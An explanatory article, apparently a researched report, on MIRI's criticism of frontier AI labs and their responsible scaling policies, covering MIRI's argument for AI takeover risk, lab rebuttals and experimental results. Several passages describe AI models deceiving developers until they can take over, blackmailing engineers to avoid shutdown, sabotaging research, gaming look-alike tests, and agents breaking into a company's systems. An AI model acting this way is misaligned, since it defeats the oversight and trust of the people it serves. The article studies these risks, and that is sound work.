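# MIRI's criticism of frontier AI labs and responsible scaling policies since 2022

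## MIRI, the frontier labs and what a scaling policy is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 26 staff. It studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, and since 2023 its main aim has been to persuade governments to stop anyone from building them. The companies closest to building them are the frontier labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. MIRI and the labs agree that the danger is real, and in 2023 the heads of all three labs signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of their dispute concerns scaling policies, documents in which a lab sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous.

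### MIRI's turn from research to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. From 2013 its researchers worked mostly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 they moved to a set of more engineering-heavy projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares,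 who then ran the institute, wrote that this push had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, but did not find one. It also argued with other researchers and wrote up its reasons for pessimism, mainly that the field knew far too little about aligning a system smarter than its makers and was mostly working on other questions. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its opening line, that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, was close to what Yudkowsky had been writing in earnest for months.

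The advice in the post was less fatalistic than its title. A critical reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts for the sake of argument that doom is very likely and that people should work to raise the log odds of survival, and objects only to the frame of mind. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of surviving to the chance of not surviving. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, since each multiplies the odds roughly tenfold. A person who expects to lose therefore still has something worth working for. TIME nonetheless reported the post as a real change of mission, with the chance of human survival at 0%. In its own history of the period, MIRI mentions no such change and warns against both giving up and false optimism.

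MIRI made its main change of strategy in 2023, and Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained it in the January 2024 update. MIRI had become even less hopeful that a technical solution would be found in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low base. The public and policymakers had taken the argument about extinction more seriously than it expected, including when Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon wrote that these efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but that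 every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage over the medium term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and at decision makers inside the labs would do more good than philosophical argument aimed at the public. A reader objected in the comments that perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. A reply from one of MIRI's staff shows how much its policy depends on this question. He wrote that without the premise that alignment would come too late, he would be much less keen on government intervention.

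### How a scaling policy works

While MIRI was losing hope that a technical solution would be found in time, other people concerned with AI risk were trying to get the labs to limit themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a scaling policy in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a term people in the field often use for any company's version. In a scaling policy, a company commits that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, it will put specified safeguards in place before continuing, or stop. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to agree in advance on when the danger will arrive.

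It is easiest to see the parts by following an imaginary model, Juniper, through a policy of the usual kind.

Before Juniper is finished, its developer identifies the main ways an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common in METR's survey of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the model needs stronger protection. Under OpenAI's definition for biology, for example, Juniper crosses the "High" threshold if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. The comparison isolates what the model adds, since textbooks and search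 engines also help a little.

The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether Juniper can do the dangerous thing. The tests are stand-ins, because no developer will ask novices to make a real pathogen. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices, with a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, and with tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, because otherwise it will look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include an intention to do this.

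The developer has to repeat the tests because Juniper keeps improving. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, gives nine times the effective compute.

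If the tests suggest that Juniper has crossed the threshold, the developer must put the required safeguards in place, which are mostly security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Juniper without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what customers can get from the model. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls that exempt trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

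And if the safeguards are not ready? Under OpenAI's framework the company does not release a model that has reached High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Juniper could stay inside the company, under suitable security, while the engineers caught up. OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. At that level the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company means to release anything. Of the twelve policies that METR examined in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. (Anthropic counted towards both figures, under an older version; it has since made its firm promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.)

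This last rule matters most, because without it the policy would amount to a testing plan. It also depends on the company's own judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. Outside review is required only in certain cases, such as a heavily redacted report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

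That threshold is much harder to pin down than the one for biology. Under Anthropic's current policy, it is crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, and the pace seems likely to increase further. For example, if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, because the second year's growth multiplies the first. The aim is to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human input. Anthropic concedes that it has found the threshold difficult to define in operational terms.

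### Three vocabularies and a list of versions

The three large labs use different terms for similar systems of safeguards. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter protection. ASL-2 was the tier for models that had not yet reached a potentially harmful threshold. ASL-3 is the set of protections, described above for Juniper, against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. In the first version of the policy, "ASL" referred to both the models and their safeguards, so people still speak of "an ASL-3 model", but since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. The current version uses the tiers only for protections that Anthropic already maintains. For more capable future models, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found fixed lists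 of controls too rigid.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's policy is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The company sets each level by tracing a path by which a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need to follow it. Some levels concern misuse by people, others the automation of machine-learning research, and others misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

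The main dates are these:

- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0.
- **May 2024:** sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish policies of this kind; four more join later.
- **15 October 2024:** Anthropic's version 2.0.
- **31 March and 14 May 2025:** Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2.
- **December 2025:** METR counts twelve published policies, among them version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.
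- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic's version 3.0, a complete rewrite.
- **2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026:** Anthropic's versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.
- **8 July 2026:** Anthropic's version 3.4.

### A pause and a halt

When a developer's safeguards fall behind, a scaling policy can lead to a pause, which is a temporary stop to training or release by one or more developers until some problem is fixed. A recent example was limited to general release by one company. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay.

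MIRI wants an open-ended halt that binds every developer and is enforced by governments. The goal in its 2024 update is an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems drastically better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. If governments are not ready for that, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Neither is meant to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all important mental abilities.

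People often confuse a pause by one company with a halt that binds everyone, and so use arguments against one to criticize the other. Anthropic's main reason for not promising to pause alone is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious objection to a pause by one company, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone, so MIRI could accept it without changing its position. The main doubt about such a halt is whether governments would agree to it and could enforce it. MIRI calls these difficulties obvious, and until recently they were its reason for putting more hope in technical work.

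### Who speaks for MIRI

Bourgon has been chief executive since June 2023. When MIRI announced the appointment that October, it also made Soares president and Yudkowsky chair of the board, the latter in recognition of how much his views already influenced the institute's direction. The board gave each of the three a separate budget for technical research because they disagreed about which directions were promising. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications, often explains the institute's positions in online discussions.

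MIRI also has a Technical Governance Team, which works on questions such as how to verify what other people's computers are being used for. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced its launch, and MIRI's 2026 *Team* page lists four researchers under that title. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, mentions six of the team's papers. The team also has its own blog, which MIRI presents as the team's opinions and updates.

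One person's views can easily be mistaken for MIRI's. The strategy update is an institutional document, and so is *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), testimony to a US Senate forum in which Bourgon explicitly offered MIRI's perspective. "Death with dignity" was Yudkowsky's own post, although its title attributed the strategy to MIRI. The TIME article also appeared under his name, though MIRI later cited it with approval. Estimates of the chance of doom are personal too. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and has stopped saving for retirement, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). MIRI's strategy update gives no official figure and notes that its staff have different levels of hope.

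### The dispute

MIRI's leaders believe that no company can safely build superintelligence with current methods, and that a company's own safety policy is no substitute for a government-enforced halt. Amodei (2026) gives the labs' answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build these systems and how societies govern them, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

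## The theoretical case that current methods cannot make superintelligence safe

Three texts set out most of MIRI's case that nobody can safely build superintelligence with current methods. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which he called a poorly organized list of rants. *The Problem* (2025) is an institutional statement from MIRI. Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public.

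Yudkowsky argues that people won't work out how to align a superintelligence in time, because they have a deadline and must not fail even once. He thinks the problem is solvable. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept a system powerful enough to change the world's situation if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it wasn't provably safe and didn't share human values exactly.

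### Five premises

Put together from the three texts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will not stop at the human level, and the systems that come after it will pursue long-term goals persistently.
2. Training does not let developers choose what those goals are.
3. Good behaviour in a system too weak to take over does not show how a stronger one will behave when it can.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both a reason to get rid of humanity and the means.
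5. Nobody can correct the first serious failure, because nobody survives it.

MIRI concludes from these arguments that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI illustrates persistence with the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about chess but makes a new plan and keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. MIRI thinks that any system able to finish long projects in a surprising world will have to behave similarly. It also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to far outplaying every human in three days. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter restatement of the case, starts from the same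 expectation, that an AI able to do science at all will probably outperform people immediately or very soon after.

The premise about goals depends on how training works. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, and the score measures only behaviour. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour. An AI that wanted to help people would give helpful answers, but so would one that wanted high ratings, or one that wanted its developer to release it. MIRI uses the term inner alignment for the problem of getting a particular goal into a system. Choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue is a separate problem, outer alignment, which MIRI considers less fundamental because developers are so far from being able to install any goal on purpose.

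MIRI's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection in effect optimized our ancestors only for passing on their genes. People nonetheless ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, a taste that used to be a fair guide to nutrition, and once they were clever enough they invented junk food and contraception.

Yudkowsky thinks a system's abilities won't go astray the way its goals can, because training corrects mistaken beliefs when they lead to wrong predictions, for example about how much weight a bridge can bear. Training doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to score well on every training example. He concludes that once a system can handle situations far from its training, its abilities will carry over better than its alignment.

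MIRI argues that good behaviour in a weaker AI system does not show that a more capable one will be safe. It compares such testing to vetting a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know they are being watched, which would reveal nothing about whether they would abuse real power. A system that meant to take over later would have every reason to behave well until then. Even without such a plan, a more capable system has options that a weaker one never had to consider. Yudkowsky roughly guesses that if deception of developers is typical of superintelligence's problems in how early it appears, about half of those problems would first appear after the system had begun to deceive its developers.

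MIRI thinks a badly aligned superintelligence would turn on people because they might interfere with its efforts to keep running, keep its present goal and control more resources, not because it would hate them. Doing these three things makes an AI more likely to achieve almost any goal. MIRI estimates that a superintelligence would be at least as powerful as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never sleep. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although MIRI grants that physical experiments would slow them down.

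Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time people run a system able to kill everyone. He allows that they can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. But he argues that engineers normally get difficult things right by failing and trying again, and here the failure they would learn most from would kill them before they could try again.

### What this does to a scaling policy

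The premise about good behaviour in weaker systems is the one that most undermines a scaling policy. Suppose training has given Juniper, the imaginary model from the previous section, goals nobody intended. If tests revealed this, the developer would stop, and the policy would have worked. If tests missed it but the failure were recoverable, the developer could repair the damage and write a better policy. But if Juniper's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to take over, and the first such failure is final, then no test result of this kind can justify going ahead. The policy requires the company to stop until its safeguards are adequate, but the company has no way of finding out when they are.

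A company that applied its policy honestly would therefore stop and not resume. MIRI thinks even this would not be enough, because less careful companies would continue. In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that five other developers would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought only a complete worldwide halt to both hardware and software progress could lift this deadline. He did not treat such a halt as a real option, but by 2025 MIRI was asking for something close to it.

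The argument doesn't apply to everything in a scaling policy. A classifier that stops customers from getting help with a pathogen can be useful even if nobody understands the model's goals. MIRI objects to relying on such policies for superintelligence, and Soares judged the labs' policies inadequate in 2023.

### How much people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky the same month. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) opens with nineteen substantial points of agreement. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He accepts that training an AI to earn a reward doesn't generally make the reward its goal, and that a capable system could have almost any motive and still score well. He also agrees that developers have to get alignment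 right on the first critical try.

But he doesn't think it follows that researchers can't learn much about alignment beforehand. He wrote that they already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding a model's insides that they couldn't yet meet. They could also study deception in advance. If they failed to solve it, they would die without seeing the later problems, but if they solved it, they could then study those problems too. So in his view, the fact that deception hides other failures does little to lower the overall chance of success.

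Christiano also doubts that alignment has to survive a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones, because he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require it. He expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more capable. He thinks this makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities for long, since training rewards impressive work and selects against systems that hold back. Before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machines, he expects them to have one that can do something slightly less impressive.

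Christiano also considers evolution a weak analogy, because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a closer one. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might stop working at a level far above present human abilities. Yudkowsky also cites MIRI's unsuccessful search for a formula that would make an agent let people shut it down. Christiano gives such failures little weight, because he thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

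MIRI can accept that training is gradual and still point out that there will be a first time when takeover is a real option for an AI. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the first dangerous system is than the last safe one. If the two are nearly alike, what people learn from the safe system should mostly apply to the dangerous one, but that evidence is worth much less if the gap is vast. Even a small gap could be a problem if the earlier system was only waiting for its chance. The case therefore depends more on the speed of progress than is apparent from its premises alone. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that the essay in effect relies on a very fast takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence), and raised the possibility that people could have three years to work with near-human systems.

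The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint about the 2025 book in a review that Bensinger quotes. MacAskill thinks the book skips the crucial period between near-human AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, he argues, people could use huge amounts of AI labour to align each new generation of models, so they would never have to align a superintelligence without AI help.

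### AI systems as alignment researchers

The labs have much the same plan. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on it, admitting at the time that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes more recent work. In one experiment, Claude looked for good ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. In another, Claude autonomously trained models to improve their scores on public benchmarks of alignment failures.

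MIRI has three objections to the plan. The most basic is that any AI capable enough to solve the problem will also be capable enough to be dangerous and will not yet be aligned, so developers would have to trust it to do the work meant to make it trustworthy.

They would also have to check what it produced. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's most important alignment technique, trains a model to give answers that human evaluators rate highly. MIRI argues that the technique stops working once evaluators cannot understand the proposals they are rating. Yudkowsky doubts that people could ever check a plan that was powerful enough to save the world and that they could not have thought of themselves.

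Even if an AI produced a correct solution to alignment, somebody in authority would have to recognize it. Soares has doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether alignment had progressed, and *The Problem* gives MIRI's reasons for a similar doubt. MIRI imagines a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment. Its founders would need to pick out the few people able to spot a fatal flaw from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Those experts would then need the power to reject every proposal, possibly for a long time. MIRI thinks there are too few such experts. More money or AI labour would not remove the difficulty, because it is partly bureaucratic. Plentiful AI labour might even make it worse by producing more plausible proposals than anyone could judge.

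Christiano's reply is mostly about timing. He expects AI to help with alignment in small ways well before it is catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding their faults and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can greatly speed up alignment research too. He grants that if people can't solve alignment, there is no guarantee that AIs will. But his argument weakens the claim that AI will improve itself to a lethal level before it has been much use for anything else. He also points out that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is far easier than finding one.

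How much that helps depends on what needs checking. If an AI proposes a training method that should make models less deceptive on a benchmark, people can try it and look at the scores, as in Anthropic's experiments. But nobody can safely test whether a method will still work on a system able to overpower its makers. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Its results are good evidence that AI can do the measurable part of alignment research, but MIRI's objection is mainly about the rest.

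### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared six months before the company's first scaling policy. It treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question and divides the possible answers into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. Anthropic's safety work would then matter less, though it might bring the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic expects its research to make the most difference here. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the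 development of dangerous AI. In a case nearly as bad, the answer might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

Anthropic gives two reasons for finding out by experiment. It thinks theorists working without real systems will worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Its second reason, which directly answers MIRI, is that some of the most serious problems may appear only in near-human systems, so researchers need such systems to study those problems and learn how to deal with them.

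Anthropic's approach is weakest at detecting the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic expects the failure of its safety techniques to be a key sign. Yet it also warns that the worst cases might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. In those cases the techniques would seem to work, so Anthropic would recognize the danger late or not at all. It therefore assumes that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. MIRI would accept that rule, but it doesn't believe that experiments on weaker models can supply the evidence.

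### Amodei's reply, and whether it describes MIRI fairly

By January 2026 the company's chief executive, Amodei, was more openly dismissive of the pessimists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the view that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power. In his version, a model learns from many different tasks that power helps with all of them, and applies that lesson in the real world.

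Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague conceptual argument for a proof. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong. In particular, he rejects the assumption that a model must pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up many humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. Developers can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

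Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is inside a video game where it has to beat everyone else, and testing might not reveal any of this. His answer to that difficulty is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which could in principle reveal what the model would do in situations nobody can test. If it worked well enough, developers would not have to rely on outward behaviour, so this is his most direct reply to MIRI's board game. Yudkowsky had raised two doubts about interpretability in 2022. Seeing that a model is planning murder doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't, and training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

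Bensinger has accused Amodei of opening the essay with straw men. Shapira's interview with MIRI's Harlan Stewart, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, includes a segment on the same charge under the heading of inevitability. Amodei names nobody from MIRI in these passages, but the position he describes is close enough to MIRI's for a fair comparison.

Bensinger is largely right about inevitability. Yudkowsky writes that nothing on his list is about what is impossible in principle, and a section of MIRI's *The Problem* explains how governments can avert the catastrophe. MIRI's figure of more than 90% assumes they don't act. Still, Yudkowsky treats extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so Amodei exaggerates only a little on that narrower question.

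MIRI says that Stockfish relentlessly pursues one goal and that a superintelligence would be similarly stubborn, but its argument doesn't require the goal to be single or narrow. It compares what training produces to human beings, who want ice cream, slapstick comedy and many other things.

Amodei's account of the pessimists also omits the first and most important premise of MIRI's argument, that developers cannot choose the goals that training produces. He presents a very similar idea a little later as his own "more moderate" view: AI is grown more than built, its behaviour is unpredictable, and some of what emerges may be coherent and destructive. He and MIRI therefore agree more about how misalignment could arise than the essay suggests, but they disagree widely about the odds. Amodei denies that misalignment is even probable from first principles, and thinks humanity's chances are good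 if it acts carefully.

### What experiments on present models can show

MIRI's pessimism looks well founded if training only changes a model's behaviour in situations like those it trained on, but Amodei's hopes look more reasonable if training can give a model a character that holds up in unfamiliar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models. They placed the models in fictional dilemmas that tempted them to do things such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

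Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%. But this training mostly taught the models to pass tests resembling the training examples, and it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits.

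The researchers then tried training examples much less like the test. They wrote conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, but has nothing to gain and takes no action of its own. They got the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 1/28 as much text as the largest set of look-alike examples, and this model did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

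In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does.

These results count against the strongest form of MIRI's claim, that today's training only ever changes surface behaviour, because training on advice changed how models acted in a very different setting. The failed remedy, though, is a small example of what MIRI warns about. The developers trained against a problem and the scores improved, but the underlying tendency remained. They discovered this only because they had another test to compare with.

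It is also unclear how well the better method will scale or generalize. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic has used the techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence of how the techniques scale. They acknowledge that the techniques may work less well on more capable models, though they had seen no sign of this. They also can't fully explain some of their results, such as why training on documents teaches the constitution better than training on conversations, which makes it harder to predict how the methods will work in new settings.

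None of these results is direct evidence about superintelligence. The models could not have taken over the world, so the experiments did not test what they would do if they could. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. They also wrote that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

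*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that MIRI's theory cannot be tested against evidence. It was written for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The charge is fair against the claim about the final step, because if MIRI is right, nobody would survive the test. It is less fair against the premise about goals, which predicts that training on good behaviour will leave gaps in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can look for those gaps now, and they have found some that training closes and others that it doesn't. If the gaps kept shrinking as models became more capable, MIRI's confidence would be harder to justify, even though the final step would remain untested.

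Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said in an exchange that Bensinger published that the 2025 book had failed to justify its central claim, that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone on current trends. He added that much weaker claims would be enough for most of the decisions at stake. Bensinger agreed that those weaker claims deserved far more emphasis. He wrote that MIRI cares much less about whether someone puts the risk at 20–50% or much higher than about whether they agree that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle.

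## MIRI's 2023 review of the labs' written policies

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collects the answers, which came out on 27 October, and lists the nine areas the companies had to cover.

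Soares reviewed the answers four days later, the day before the summit, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He wrote in his own name, with help from Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely. Soares had only skimmed them and filled some of the gaps with what he already knew about the companies. They left out Inflection, a late addition to the list.

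### The government's questions

The nine areas were responsible capability scaling; model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; reporting to governments and users; security, including the security of model weights; ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities; labels for AI-generated material; research on AI's risks; preventing misuse; and controls on training data.

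Soares thought most of these were fine things to ask for. He considered evaluations harmless at worst, and thought they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He liked labels on AI-generated material mainly as a step towards finding everyone who was building AI and checking that they took basic precautions. He thought controls on training data were a minor matter.

He was much less happy with the first area. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote, arguing that any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk. He also disliked the government's request for research to "identify and address" emerging risks, because it suggested to him a lab that watches its models, fixes each problem as it appears and carries on. He expected anyone paying careful attention to conclude eventually that the whole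 modern approach to AI does not scale safely to superintelligence, and he wanted the wording to leave room for abandoning that approach.

On security, he wanted the government to say explicitly that companies can't keep publishing model weights indefinitely. He thought that at some point, possibly within a year and possibly in a few decades, publishing the weights of the most capable models would almost guarantee human extinction. Meta, which published its weights on principle, came last in his ranking.

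### The rankings

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had already scored the same answers in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The 15 reviewers gave each company up to two points for each of 42 practices the government recommended, then converted the totals into percentages and letter grades.

| Company | Soares's rank | Gray's rank | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues |
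|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (tied) | 82% (B) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 (tied) | 74% (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 75% (C) |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 75% (C) |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 58% (E) |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 48% (F) |

Soares would have given all six companies an F, though he said some earned a much higher F than others. He put Anthropic only a little ahead of OpenAI, mostly because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously, and he said he might have missed signs that OpenAI took it just as seriously. Both he and Gray saw a large gap between those two companies and the rest, and another between Amazon and Meta.

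The main difference from the percentages is where OpenAI ranks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues asked whether a company followed the government's recommendations, and OpenAI lost points because it had not yet published a scaling policy. Microsoft, which only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy, finished ahead of OpenAI by about one point out of 84. Soares and Gray cared more about whether a company understood the danger. Gray, for example, liked that OpenAI again admitted its alignment techniques would not scale.

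Gray also changed Soares's mind about Google DeepMind. Soares had first placed it below Microsoft because it seemed to steer the discussion towards short-term problems such as bias. Gray pointed out that DeepMind mentioned the risk of a model helping someone to build a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes. He did, however, criticise DeepMind's answer on how it monitored misuse of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. The company described using its logs to measure the benefits to science, but did not discuss whether anyone was using the system to design something harmful.

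Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents. Knowing that one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000 is little help in judging which is safer. Unless a company argued with the questions or gave a plainly bad answer, he found little to evaluate, and he thought a serious comparison would have to look at what the companies had done. The same limitation applies to his and Soares's rankings, which are quick judgements by two well-informed readers and differ in their order at the top.

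### Scaling as the default

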